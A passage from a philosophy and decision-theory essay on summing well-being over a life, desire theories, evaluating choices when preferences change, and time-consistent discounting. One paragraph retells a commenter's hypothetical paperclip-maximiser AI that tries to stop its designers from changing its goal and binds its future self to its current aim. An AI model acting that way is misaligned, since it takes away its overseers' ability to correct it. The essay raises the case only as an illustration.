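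His own solution is to value the whole sequence rather than add or average its periods. Someone who wants to keep the stage sum can instead accept that the long, drab life is better. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, a commentary on Parfit's essay, argues for this in small steps. A life twice as long as the fifty wonderful years, with each year about 95% as good, is surely better. So is a life twice as long again, with each year 95% as good as in the second life. The steps can continue until the years are barely worth living. If each life is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), the last life is better than the first.

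In a stage sum, each step multiplies the total by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. After 90 steps, the quality of a year has fallen to 1% of its starting level, and the life lasts about 6 × 10^28 years. Heathwood suggests that we are poor at imagining such durations and that we care less than we should about the distant future. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart offered much the same explanations in 1927, when he accepted the conclusion. These explanations weaken the intuition that the short life is better but don't refute it, and a few philosophers prefer to deny that "better than" is transitive. Still, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject either transitivity or a particular step, and each step on its own looks like an improvement.

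### Adding up satisfied desires

So far the stage utilities have measured feelings. If Bob's entries instead record what he wanted and whether he got it, the total has to be a sum of satisfied desires. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) argues that theories that equate well-being with getting what you want need a principle for combining desires, and distinguishes four candidates. The most important contrast for Bob is Parfit's distinction between summative and global theories.

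A summative theory gives a positive number to each of a person's fulfilled desires and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with numbers further from zero for stronger desires. The value of the life is the sum. The choice of unit makes no difference, provided that we can compare the strengths of different desires. The zero point is also fixed, because a desire that the person doesn't have contributes nothing.

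A global theory counts only desires about one's life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole. It would count a wish by Bob to spend his life as a collector, but not his local desire to see a particular film tonight. Parfit prefers global theories, largely because of a case about an addictive drug.

Derek Parfit imagines telling you that he will make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself. It would become very painful if it went unmet for more than an hour, but he gives you ample supplies, so that never happens. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

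Parfit's argument against summative theories runs as follows:

1. On a summative theory, your life goes better if the total strength of your fulfilled desires, minus that of your unfulfilled ones, goes up.
2. The drug gives you a very strong new desire every morning, and you fulfil it.
3. You would prefer not to be addicted, and later you would like to be cured, but these desires are much weaker than the morning ones. The addiction costs you little beyond the bother of carrying supplies.
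4. So on a summative theory, the drug makes your life go better.
5. It doesn't make your life go better.

Suppose satisfying the morning desire adds 9 to your total each day, and frustrating your wish to be free of the drug subtracts 2. Your total then rises by 7 a day, or 2,555 a year, and your days are otherwise unchanged.

Parfit argues that we can't fix the sum by leaving out desires that a person would prefer not to have, because this would leave out too much. Someone in great pain has an intense desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If we ignore the desire, we have to conclude that the pain isn't bad for them.

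A global theory avoids the problem because it counts only your wish not to become an addict and your later wish to stop being one. It doesn't separately count your desire for each morning's injection, because you already took all those mornings into account when you formed your view of the addiction.

Heathwood doubts that a theory can rely on the distinction between global and local desires. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, which is as large a desire as most people ever have, but it was not about his whole life. If it counts as global because it concerns a part of his life considered as a whole, then a desire for an injection this morning might count too, since the injection can also be considered as a whole.

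Global theories also have trouble with self-sacrifice. In Heathwood (2019), *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you divert it onto yourself because you think their lives matter as much as yours. You prefer that outcome, all things considered, but it is hardly the best one for you. A summative theory can explain why, since by dying you lose all the desires you would have gone on to satisfy. A global theory can't give this explanation, because it holds that your overall preference decides what is good for you.

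### Is the addict really no better off?

Heathwood defends summing by attacking the fifth premise. He finds it hard to imagine wanting something very strongly, knowing that it is happening, still wanting it while it happens, and getting no pleasure from it. This objection is especially awkward for Parfit, who holds that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it. On that account, the injections must be pleasant.

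If they are pleasant, the word "addiction" is misleading, because addiction normally brings distress or harm and Parfit's example involves neither. His example is more like a friend introducing you to morning coffee, which you come to crave and can easily get every day, and most of us would count that as a small favour.

You still wish not to be addicted. Heathwood compares this wish to an aversion to innocent pleasures left by a severe religious upbringing. It would be best for someone with this aversion to lose it. If she can't, she is better off having the pleasures and putting up with the aversion, as long as it is the weaker of the two.

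The reply is less convincing if the addict takes the drug with no enthusiasm at all. Heathwood's 2019 paper treats that case differently, by distinguishing being disposed to get something from finding it attractive. Warren Quinn described a man with a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man does not seem to gain anything by turning one on. If the addict reaches for the syringe in the same way, Heathwood leaves his morning desires out of the sum. Heathwood includes them if the drug does appeal to the addict, and accepts that the addict is then better off.

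Scoring a period also requires distinguishing what governs a person's choices from what attracts him. Heathwood describes a smoker who gives up and spends a month craving cigarettes. At every moment he gets what he most wants, in the sense of "want" that governs his behaviour, because he doesn't smoke. A stage utility based on his choices would be very high for that month, but he would say it was dreadful. If the utility counts only what attracts him, the month correctly gets a low score.

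This change makes a logbook harder to keep, because we can infer what people are disposed to do from their choices, but those choices don't always show what attracts them. It also moves the sum of satisfied desires a good way back towards a sum of enjoyments, and I think much of Heathwood's case for the addict depends on that. The more we picture him enjoying his mornings, the easier it is to believe that he has gained something.

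Another way to block the argument is to deny that a satisfied desire adds anything. Christoph Fehige defends this view, which he calls antifrustrationism. He holds that an unsatisfied desire is bad for a person but a satisfied one is merely not bad. Peter Singer has compared the view to a ledger in which creating a desire enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. With the numbers above, the drug puts you 9 down each morning, the injection brings you back to zero, and your continuing wish to be free of the drug subtracts 2, so you are worse off, as Parfit thought.

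Another of Fehige's examples favours this view. Kate takes a pill from us and starts wanting the closest tree to Sydney Opera House to be red, which it already is, because we have painted it. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour, and on Fehige's view we haven't.

But if satisfaction can only cancel debits, no life can score above zero. A life in which you got everything you wanted would be no better for you than never having been born, and a life with one unsatisfied desire would be worse. Fehige accepts this, but few others are likely to. The view also implies that Bob would have gained nothing from acquiring a taste for films and seeing plenty of them. Heathwood's position has odd results too, since it implies that Kate would benefit if the red tree came to appeal to her. But it does allow good things to make a life better.

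### Whether a later change of mind cancels an earlier good

If Bob crosses out everything he earned from stamps, he is assuming that when he abandons a desire, the value of having satisfied it disappears too. The telescope argument already counts against this assumption in the case of enjoyment. If Bob spent an evening in May laughing at a film and by August finds that kind of film childish, his wincing at the memory counts toward August's stage utility and leaves May's unchanged.

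Parfit's account of pleasure leads to the same answer. On the theory he calls Preference-Hedonism, what is good for a person is having experiences that she wants while she is having them. Only the desires she has at each time about her state of mind at that time count, so Bob's opinion in August of his state of mind in May does not count.

Achievements are harder to assess than pleasures. Suppose a woman spends twenty years building up an advertising agency, wants its success more than anything, and gets it. At fifty she comes to despise advertising. Any pleasure she took in the work still counts, for the same reason that Bob's evening at the cinema does. But she also wanted to make a success of her career, and it is less obvious that this success still counts in her favour.

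The Success Theory, as Parfit calls it, counts all of a person's desires about her own life, including desires about things she will never experience. It lets later events affect how well an earlier part of a life went. Parfit imagines a father who tries to give his children a good start and is then exiled and never hears of them again. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. Parfit argues that anyone who holds the theory should count this as bad for the father, even if he never finds out and even if it happens after his death, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't one.

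The woman's case is different, because her agency did succeed. The children's troubles mean that the father never got what he wanted, whereas she got what she wanted and then stopped wanting it. On a summative version of the Success Theory, her change of mind therefore leaves the old entries alone and may add new ones. Say the success was worth 5 a year to her for twenty years, which makes 100. If she then spends fifteen years wishing, with a strength of 3, that she had done something else, she loses 45 and finishes on 55. If the regret has a strength of 8, she loses 120 and finishes on −20. If she simply loses interest, and has no wish about it either way, she keeps the full 100. Her regret can outweigh the success, but it doesn't cancel it. (These figures let a desire count for more the longer she has it. Parfit mentions this as a possible feature of the Success Theory, and suspects that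 it is a weakness.)

A global theory gives no such clear result for the woman. In the drug case, you have the same preference about the addiction as a whole before and after the injection, so it is easy to say which life you globally prefer. But the woman preferred a life in advertising at thirty and prefers a different one at fifty. Counting only global preferences doesn't settle which of these two preferences decides how well her life has gone. Whether the abandoned preference gives her any reason to act now is a further question about how to weigh preferences from different times.

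Her reasons for changing her mind can also matter. If she learns that her clients' sales rose for reasons unrelated to her campaigns, she should correct the old entries, as the astronomer corrects an estimate of the nova, because she never had the success she thought she had. But if she knew all the facts and now simply cares about other things, there is no error to correct.

She might insist that she made a different kind of error, because selling people things they didn't need was never worth wanting. That claim makes most sense under what Parfit calls an Objective List Theory, which holds that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If she is right, the success did little for her even at thirty, when she was proudest of it, and her later contempt comes from discovering this. But if building the agency was a real achievement, it remains one however she now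 feels about it.

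## Judging each decision by its own effects

On the morning of 14 June, Bob has a free day and 100 stamps that he no longer likes. He can throw out five stamps, which is worth +5 by his new preferences, or see a film, which is worth +10. If he has kept his old logbook entries, his total is +100, and he will end the day with 105 or 110. If he has crossed them out, his total is zero, and he will end with 5 or 10. In both cases, seeing the film leaves him with 5 more points than throwing out the stamps.

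A commenter on PlatypusNinja's post makes the general point. If Bob's total so far is P, and his two options would add a and b to it, then

(P + a) − (P + b) = a − b.

P cancels, so Bob can choose without knowing it and without deciding which old entries to keep. The commenter seems to have meant this as a criticism, because if comparing totals and comparing options always lead to the same choice, Bob gains nothing by giving up the total. Someone replied that giving it up might help if P were infinite. Both totals would then be infinite and Bob couldn't subtract one from the other, but a − b could still be finite. The person who suggested this doubted it would help much.

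The argument assumes that Bob's choice can't affect P. That is true of old entries in a logbook, but not of every measure of how a life has gone. On the Success Theory, the exiled father's years of raising his children count as less successful if their lives later go badly. If he could help them now by sending money, his choice would affect the score of those earlier years. If that score is P_a when he sends the money and P_b when he doesn't, the options differ by (a − b) + (P_a − P_b). He can still leave the rest of his past out of the comparison, but he has to count the improvement in his earlier years as an effect of sending the money.

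P cancels only because the measure is a sum. If it were an average, Bob would have to consider his past to tell whether an extra year raised his score. He would also have to do so if the value of a film depended on which films he had already seen.

Finally, Bob has to score both options on the same scale. If he triples the score for the stamps but forgets to triple the film's, he gets 15 against 10 and stays at home. P cancels here too, but a − b is meaningless.

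### Three ways to count the effects

Bob still needs a way to work out a and b. The advice to judge each decision by its own effects could mean at least three things, which give different answers when preferences change.

Write R_t(k) for the score that the agent's preferences at time t give to the step taken at time k. When Bob adds or removes stamps, this is the utility increment U_t(s_{k+1}) − U_t(s_k), and when he sees a film it is 10. If he makes a decision at time t and looks ahead as far as time T, he could score an option by

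- its immediate effect only: R_t(t)
- all its effects, by his present preferences: R_t(t) + R_t(t+1) + … + R_t(T−1)
- all its effects, by the preferences he will hold at each step: R_t(t) + R_{t+1}(t+1) + … + R_{T−1}(T−1)

The second is present-function evaluation and the third is real-time evaluation. They differ only in the subscripts, so they agree whenever preferences stay fixed.

Suppose that on 13 June, when Bob's album is empty, a dealer offers him 100 free stamps. Fetching them would take all day, so he would miss a festival where he could see five films. Bob knows that he will lose interest in stamps overnight and throw them all away the next day.

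| Method | Fetch the stamps | See the films |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 100 | 50 |
| Present-function | 0 | 50 |
| Real-time | 200 | 50 |

Present-function evaluation favours the films, because gaining 100 stamps and then losing them has no net value under Bob's preferences on 13 June. Real-time evaluation favours the stamps, because Bob will be glad both to get them and later to get rid of them.

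Bob would write the real-time figures in his logbook, so the commenter is right that comparing options is equivalent to comparing totals if Bob uses real-time evaluation. The equivalence fails if he uses present-function evaluation, because he then chooses the cinema and his logbook total ends up 150 points lower. Dropping the total therefore changes his choices only if he also stops scoring future steps by future preferences.

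PlatypusNinja's post doesn't recommend a method. In the comments, someone who appears to be PlatypusNinja chooses present preferences, arguing that a government that counted future ones could "wirehead" its citizens, altering their brains so that they were easily pleased. Another commenter raises the case of someone who wants to be buried after death. Present-function evaluation counts that wish as a reason to arrange the burial, but real-time evaluation gives the burial no weight because the person has no preferences by then.

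The same three formulas appear under the names myopic, initial and real-time reward in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which compares goals for an AI system when the preferences it serves can change. Initial reward uses the preferences held at the start, while present-function evaluation uses the preferences the agent has at the time of each decision, so the two match only at the first decision.

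Counting only the immediate effect is the hardest of the three to defend. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines being in agony that will end for good in one more minute. If he presses a button, the agony will stop at once but return within a few minutes and last for fifty years. If all that mattered were improving his present state of mind, he should press it. Parfit calls this view absurd and distinguishes it from the view that people have most reason to do what best fulfils their present desires. A man in agony can now want, very strongly, not to suffer for the next fifty years, and present-function evaluation counts that desire in full.

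The immediate effect is sometimes enough, such as when Bob's choice has no later consequences, or when the score he gives to a state already reflects everything it will lead to. In the second case, though, he looked ahead when he worked out the score.

### Fifty points today for one point a day

The post *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function* describes a trade in which the poster would accept −50 units of utility today in return for +1 on every following day. The poster worries that tomorrow the daily benefit might seem neutral, or even bad. The poster's preferences had changed before, since the poster was planning to teach mathematics but had once thought that being a neurosurgeon would be better.

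If the poster counts only the immediate effect, the trade scores −50, so the poster would reject it. With present-function evaluation, the trade scores N − 50 over N days. It breaks even on day 50 and is worth taking over any longer horizon, with a score of 315 after a year.

For real-time evaluation, we need to know how likely the poster's preferences are to change. Suppose that each day there is a probability h that the benefit becomes permanently neutral before the poster enjoys it that day. The benefit on day 1 then counts with probability 1 − h, the benefit on day 2 with probability (1 − h)², and so on. With no end date, the expected gain is

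(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + … = (1 − h)/h.

This is the number of days the poster can expect to enjoy the benefit. The trade is worthwhile if that number is more than 50, which requires h to be less than 1/51, or just under 2%. If h is 1%, the expected gain is 99 and the trade has a net value of +49. If h is 2%, the expected gain is 49 and the net value is −1. If h is 5%, the expected gain is only 19.

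A daily probability of 1/51 is high, implying about a 50% chance of losing interest within five weeks. Someone with a 20% chance of losing interest each year can expect about 1,635 good days, so real-time evaluation also strongly favours the trade. It is more serious if the benefit could become bad. If the same person, after losing interest, would count −1 for every remaining day and could not get out of the trade, its expected value would be positive over the first few years but negative over any horizon longer than about seven years.

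A commenter proposes a general version of this calculation, in which the poster assigns a probability to each utility function that might replace the present one and maximises the expected result. The poster similarly compares the trade to buying gold, which is a good investment if you expect the price to rise. But the price of gold is in the same currency when you buy and when you sell. As Bob's logbook showed, the calculation above needs the further assumption that a point of utility also stays the same size.

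The probability h doesn't appear in the present-function calculation. This seems odd if the daily benefit is something like the pleasure of a new hobby, because the poster would be giving up 50 points for a hobby they expect to find dull next week. Whether h should matter depends on what the poster wants now. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises tonight, I probably want this only if I will still feel like swimming then. If the poster's desire for the hobby is like that, their current utility function assigns zero to a dull day, and both methods give (1 − h)/h.

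They differ on desires that are not conditional in this way. Suppose the +1 a day comes from knowing that a charity is feeding a child. The poster may want the child to eat whether or not the poster still cares next year. Present-function evaluation then favours the trade no matter how likely the poster is to stop caring, which seems right.

### Reasons to use present preferences

The first comment on the post argues for present-function evaluation with an example. Suppose you know that someone will break into your house tonight and rewire your brain so that you become determined to commit mass murder. You presumably won't buy knives today, while you still look sane, to make things easier for your future self. Instead, you will warn people so that they can stop you. The commenter concludes that you make choices based on what you care about now.

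This is strong evidence against using real-time evaluation for every decision, because on that method the murders count in favour of the knives. But the example is persuasive partly because the murders harm other people. The poster replied that it makes sense to resist a change that would be so bad for everyone else, and asked why other people's present preferences should count if one's own future preferences don't. The commenter answered that other people's preferences count for you because you care about them.

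Another of the commenter's examples has no victims. A man who longs to climb Everest learns that someone will rewire him to enjoy lying on a sofa. The commenter says that this gives him no reason to lie on the sofa now, which seems right. But suppose the rewiring will certainly happen tonight, and the shops will be shut tomorrow. He would be sensible to buy a comfortable sofa this afternoon, even though he has no use for it yet. So a future desire that we don't share now can affect what we should do, at least if it is harmless and easy to satisfy.

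A blog post from 2014, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, has a pair of examples that differ in a similar way. In one, you love Disney's water parks, and you can pay £100 to join a twenty-year waiting list for a new one. You know that you won't like water parks by then. In the other, you can choose your country's immigration policy for twenty years from now. You hold liberal views, but expect to drift into illiberal ones. The post's verdict is that you shouldn't join the waiting list but should choose the liberal policy, which means using your future preferences in the first case and your present ones in the second. (A third example, about a friendship, seems to need a compromise between the two.)

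I think present-function evaluation can give the right answer in both cases. Your present desire to visit the water park is presumably conditional on still enjoying water parks when you get there, so even by today's preferences the ticket is a waste of £100. Your support for a liberal policy is not conditional on continuing to support it. You think the policy would be better for the country and your later self will be wrong about this. Real-time evaluation cannot treat the two cases differently, because it uses only what you will want when the time comes.

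### Caring about what one will want later

Someone who decides using only their present preferences can still treat their later self badly. A commenter on the delayed gratification post imagines a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, whose designers will change its goal in a year or two. It would first try to prevent the change. If it couldn't, it might lock its money in an account that opens only after it has made a certain number of paperclips, or pay someone to kill it if it stops making them. Failing that, it would make as many paperclips as it could before the change, even if this left it worse off afterwards. The commenter lists milder versions of these tactics for people and warns that they can make you very unhappy once your preferences have changed.

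The usual reply is that most of us, unlike the paperclip maximiser, now want our later selves to be happy and to get at least some of what they will want. Present-function evaluation counts this concern along with everything else we care about. It explains why the climber should buy the sofa but you shouldn't buy the knives. You may well want your later self to be satisfied, but you care far more about people not being stabbed.

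This works for people who have that concern. Parfit's example of a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference shows what happens without it. The man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds what happens to him as much as on any other day. He has no false beliefs about time, and he knows that the person suffering on Tuesday will be him.

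Suppose that on Monday he has to choose between an operation on Tuesday that will cause 100 points of pain and one on Wednesday that will cause 10. His present preferences include no concern for his later self on Tuesdays, so present-function evaluation gives the Tuesday operation 0 and the Wednesday one −10, and favours Tuesday. Real-time evaluation gives them −100 and −10, and favours Wednesday.

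Parfit responds by restricting which present preferences count. He describes three versions of the Present-aim Theory. On the instrumental version, you have most reason to do what would best fulfil your present desires, whatever they are. On the deliberative version, you have most reason to do what would best achieve what you would want now if you knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. Neither version rules out the preference of the man who ignores Tuesdays, because he isn't mistaken about the facts and may be thinking clearly. On the critical version, some desires are irrational in themselves and give you no good reason to act, and rationality may require other desires. Parfit holds that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains just because it falls on a Tuesday.

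The critical version can also require people to care equally about all parts of their own lives. This need not be their strongest concern. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people, knowing that the rest of his life would have been well worth living, and argues that this can be rational if he cares more about their survival than his own. Someone who meets the requirement can likewise refuse to buy the knives. But the requirement doesn't come from the agent's utility function, so anyone who adopts it can no longer judge a decision just by the agent's present preferences, whatever those are.

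Followers of Hume would reject the requirement, since they hold that a desire can't be irrational unless it rests on some mistake in reasoning or belief. I find Parfit more convincing about the Tuesday case, but nobody actually ignores Tuesdays, and what he says about it applies less clearly to real people. Many people care somewhat less about pain the further off it is. Parfit compares this with a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks in eleven months' time, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. His cut-off is as arbitrary as the Tuesday rule. A gradual decline has no such cut-off, and Parfit allows that it may be easier to defend. (Once both ordeals are less than a year away, the man will also wish he had chosen the other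 one, so his choices over time can defeat one another.)

### Should every time count equally?

Henry Sidgwick held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, quotes this along with a similar principle from John Rawls, who thought that rationality requires impartial concern for all parts of our life. Dorsey shares this view but finds it especially hard to argue for.

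The principle of treating times equally seems to favour real-time evaluation, but it can be read in two ways. It could mean that it makes no difference when a benefit arrives. The present-function calculation for the 50-point trade already satisfies this, because it gives the benefit on day 3,000 the same weight as the benefit tomorrow. It could also mean that it makes no difference when a person holds a preference. Only this second reading conflicts with present-function evaluation, and it goes further than real-time evaluation, because it seems to give weight to preferences the person has already lost.

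Parfit discusses the second kind as part of the Self-interest Theory, the view that each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for ourselves over our whole lives. If what is best for us is getting what we want, the theory gives our future desires the same weight as our present ones. The argument is that you will have reasons later to fulfil your future desires and, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it, there is reason to promote whatever there will be a reason to promote, so you have those reasons now.

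Sidgwick himself saw a difficulty with this. An egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick thought we could equally ask the egoist why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Parfit develops this challenge by comparing "I" with "now". The Self-interest Theory allows me to favour myself over other people, but not to favour what I want now over what I will want later. Parfit argues that if a reason can apply to me without applying to everyone, it can apply to me now without applying to me at other times. If reasons have to apply at all times, he suspects they also have to apply to all people, which would rule out favouring myself. Nagel once argued for that conclusion, though he later accepted that some reasons apply only to particular people.

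A defender of the Self-interest Theory can reply that the difference between two people is deeper than the difference between two times in one person's life. I will have to live through my own future but not yours. Sidgwick agreed with common sense that the distinction between individuals is fundamental, which may be why he didn't pursue his own challenge. So the argument from "I" and "now" refutes temporal neutrality only if we accept that the two distinctions should be treated alike.

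Parfit argues more directly, using an example from Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. He believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He could treat both sets of values as preferences about how to live, and take care now not to close off a respectable middle age. Or he could give his future values no weight because he is convinced they are worthless.

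If he has to weigh all his desires equally, he can give only the first response. He would have to avoid signing petitions or joining political movements that might embarrass his more conservative later self, unless the calculation came out in favour of doing so. He could discount his later values because he might not come to hold them, but not because he thinks they are contemptible. Parfit argues that this can't be right, because giving the same weight to what you think is justified and what you think is worthless is irrational, and may not even be possible.

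This argument applies to values and ideals, not to tastes. If the young man expects to prefer quiet restaurants when he is forty, he needn't think his later self will be mistaken, so he has no such reason to ignore the preference. He could reasonably save money for the restaurants and still sign the petition.

He may think he will be wiser at forty. Parfit replies that if he can predict a particular change of view and believes the new view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind, so acting on the new view is acting on what he believes now. If he expects to become less wise, he should give his later view less weight for the same reason.

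He might instead have no idea which of his selves has better judgment, and think it arrogant to assume that his present self does. This is a reason to give his future values some weight. But plenty of other people are as likely to be right as he is, and ignoring them would be just as arrogant. If he takes the doubt seriously, he has to listen to the sensible forty-year-olds he already knows as well as the one he expects to become.

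## Dynamic consistency when preferences change

On 13 June, Bob is deciding how to spend the next day. He could go to a stamp fair and add 20 stamps to his album, or see a film. By his preferences on the 13th, the fair scores 20 and the film 10, so he plans to go to the fair. On the 14th, he has learned nothing new about either option, but by his preferences that day the fair scores −20, and he goes to the cinema.

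Bob's preferences are dynamically inconsistent. An agent is dynamically consistent if, for any two plans that are the same up to time t and differ afterwards, it ranks them in the same order at the outset as it does at t. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, adopts a version of this as an axiom, which requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's. Changing course because of new information doesn't violate dynamic consistency. If Bob had stayed at home because he heard that the fair was cancelled, that wouldn't have been inconsistent, because a sensible plan on the 13th would already have covered that case.

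Present-function evaluation is inconsistent whenever a change in preferences reorders the options still open. A commenter on PlatypusNinja's post made this objection to judging each decision separately. The person who replied, apparently PlatypusNinja, accepted the objection and said that any group's preferences will shift as tastes change and people join and leave, so any way of making decisions has to cope with inconsistency.

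Real-time evaluation avoids the problem if Bob can predict his preferences. On the 13th he would already score the fair at −20, so he would plan to see the film and then see it. In general, he would try to maximise the same total every day of his life. Past steps would add the same amount to every plan still open to him, so the ranking of those plans would not change. Dynamic consistency therefore counts in favour of real-time evaluation, the method behind the running sum. But a consistent plan can still be terrible. Someone who used this method and expected to be rewired into a murderer would buy knives in preparation and have no reason to revise the plan.

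### Discounting and Strotz's result

Plans can break down even without a change of taste as abrupt as Bob's. Shefrin (2025) explains that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds, for example by putting a job off until tomorrow and then putting it off again. One cause is discounting, or giving a reward less weight the longer you have to wait for it.

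Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a typical case. Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A hyperbolic discount function can produce both preferences. Suppose a reward k days away has weight 1/(1 + 0.2k). Then $100 today is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about 92. Thirty days earlier, the $100 is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3. Someone with these weights plans to wait for the larger sum, becomes indifferent when the smaller one is five days away, and prefers the smaller one after that.

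The formula for the weights never changes in this example. What changes is how far away the two payments are, and that is enough to reverse the person's ranking of them. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount functions rule this out. His answer was that, among functions that depend only on the length of the delay, only geometric ones guarantee consistent plans. A geometric function gives a reward k days away the weight γ^k, for some fixed number γ. (Strotz worked in continuous time, where the usual name is exponential discounting.)

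Let d(k) be the weight a person puts on a reward k days away. Whether they prefer a smaller reward on one day or a larger one the day after depends on the ratio d(k+1)/d(k), where k is the number of days until the earlier reward. As the days pass, k falls. If the ratio differs between two values of k, we can find a pair of rewards that the person ranks one way from further off and the other way from closer up. To rule out such reversals, the ratio must be the same for every k. If we call it γ and set d(0) = 1, then d(k) = γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, the later $110 is always worth 4.5% more than the earlier $100, whether the payments are a month away or due today. Counting all days equally is the special case γ = 1.

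People's patience also changes as they get older. Children plan a few months ahead and adults think about retirement. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, therefore allow the agent to use a different list of weights at each age. Write d^k_t for the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent's plans are consistent in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

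d^k_t = α_k × d^1_t for every t from k onwards.

The agent must always weight the remaining dates in the same proportions as it did at the start. The number α_k only changes the unit, as when Bob triples all his scores, so it doesn't affect choices. If we also require that weights depend only on delay, the theorem gives Strotz's result again.

The starting list of weights can have almost any shape. Suppose an agent gives time t the weight 1/t². At time 1, it values a reward at the next step a quarter as much as an immediate one. At time 10 it values the next step's reward 83% as much, and at time 100, 98% as much. This agent becomes much more patient as it ages but never abandons a plan, because at time 1 it already valued a reward at time 11 83% as much as one at time 10. An agent that first applies the one-quarter rate to every future step and later becomes more patient will want to change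 its plans.

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose all of its reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. It cares only about the present step and the next one. At every step a larger reward is one step away, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 initially values the first four rewards at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to collect at the third step and does so. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, do little harm, because the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is bounded by a sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times.

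An agent can also be inconsistent when each of its goals, taken separately, is perfectly consistent. In an example that Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses every day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with γ = 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two goals together:

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
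| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. From today's standpoint, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, so work is slightly better. But when tomorrow comes, play is worth 0.5 again and work 0.3. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

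Pitis's remedy is for the agent to carry its weights forward. After one day, it multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9, which preserves the values of 0.25 and 0.27 from its original plan. This applies the condition from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem to two goals at once, and it makes the reward for playing depend on the day in the agent's life.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

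Most agents can't decide to keep their original weights, so they need some way to deal with the change. *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*, a 1976 paper by the economist Peter Hammond, gives the example of a potential addict who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. Failing that, he would rather never take it than become addicted. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue.

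If he is naive, he ignores the coming change, starts taking the drug intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he predicts that he wouldn't stop, so he treats the plan of starting and then stopping as unavailable and never starts. If he is resolute, he starts and then stops as planned, even though by then he would rather continue.

Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 paper illustrates the difference with a numerical example. At step 1, an agent gives the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. It can take a reward of 4 immediately and get nothing afterwards, which is worth 8, or take a reward of 1 and choose again at step 2. At step 2, it can take 3 immediately, for a total of 2 + 3 = 5 by the step-1 weights, or take 1 immediately and 3 at step 3, for a total of 2 + 1 + 6 = 9.

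By step 2, however, the agent will give steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1, so the immediate 3 will be worth 9 and the other option only 6. A naive agent plans to get 9 but gets 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards from step 2, sees that it can't get 9, and accepts 8, while a resolute agent gets 9.

Strotz's own classification differs slightly. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) lists his three types as the spendthrift, who is naive; the thrift, who is sophisticated; and the precommitter, who chooses the best plan at the start and binds himself to it. As an example of precommitment, Lattimore and Hutter describe a recovering alcoholic who knows that he becomes short-sighted in the evenings and pours his alcohol away in the morning.

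The idea of resolute choice comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who defended it in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute drinker leaves the bottle in the cupboard and doesn't open it. This saves the cost of the alcohol and works even when there is no way to remove the temptation. But it is hard to say what reason he has, at nine in the evening, not to drink when he would rather drink. If he now cares about keeping to his plans more than he wants a drink, he is doing what he prefers, and we described his evening preferences wrongly. If he doesn't, he is acting against his preferences, which standard decision theory treats as a mistake. McClennen argues that people who can carry out their plans do better than people who can't, and that they may do better by the standards of their later preferences as well as their earlier ones.

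One difficulty with sophisticated choice is that it, too, may not give a definite answer. Consider again the agent that cares only about the present step and the next. If it expects to collect the reward at the next step, it waits, because that reward is larger. If it expects to wait at the next step, it collects now, because otherwise it would get nothing within the period it cares about. So it could collect at every odd-numbered step or at every even-numbered one, and in either case its expectations would be correct. The agent at step 1 would prefer the even-numbered pattern, which brings it 2/3 instead of 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter regard this lack of a unique answer as another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

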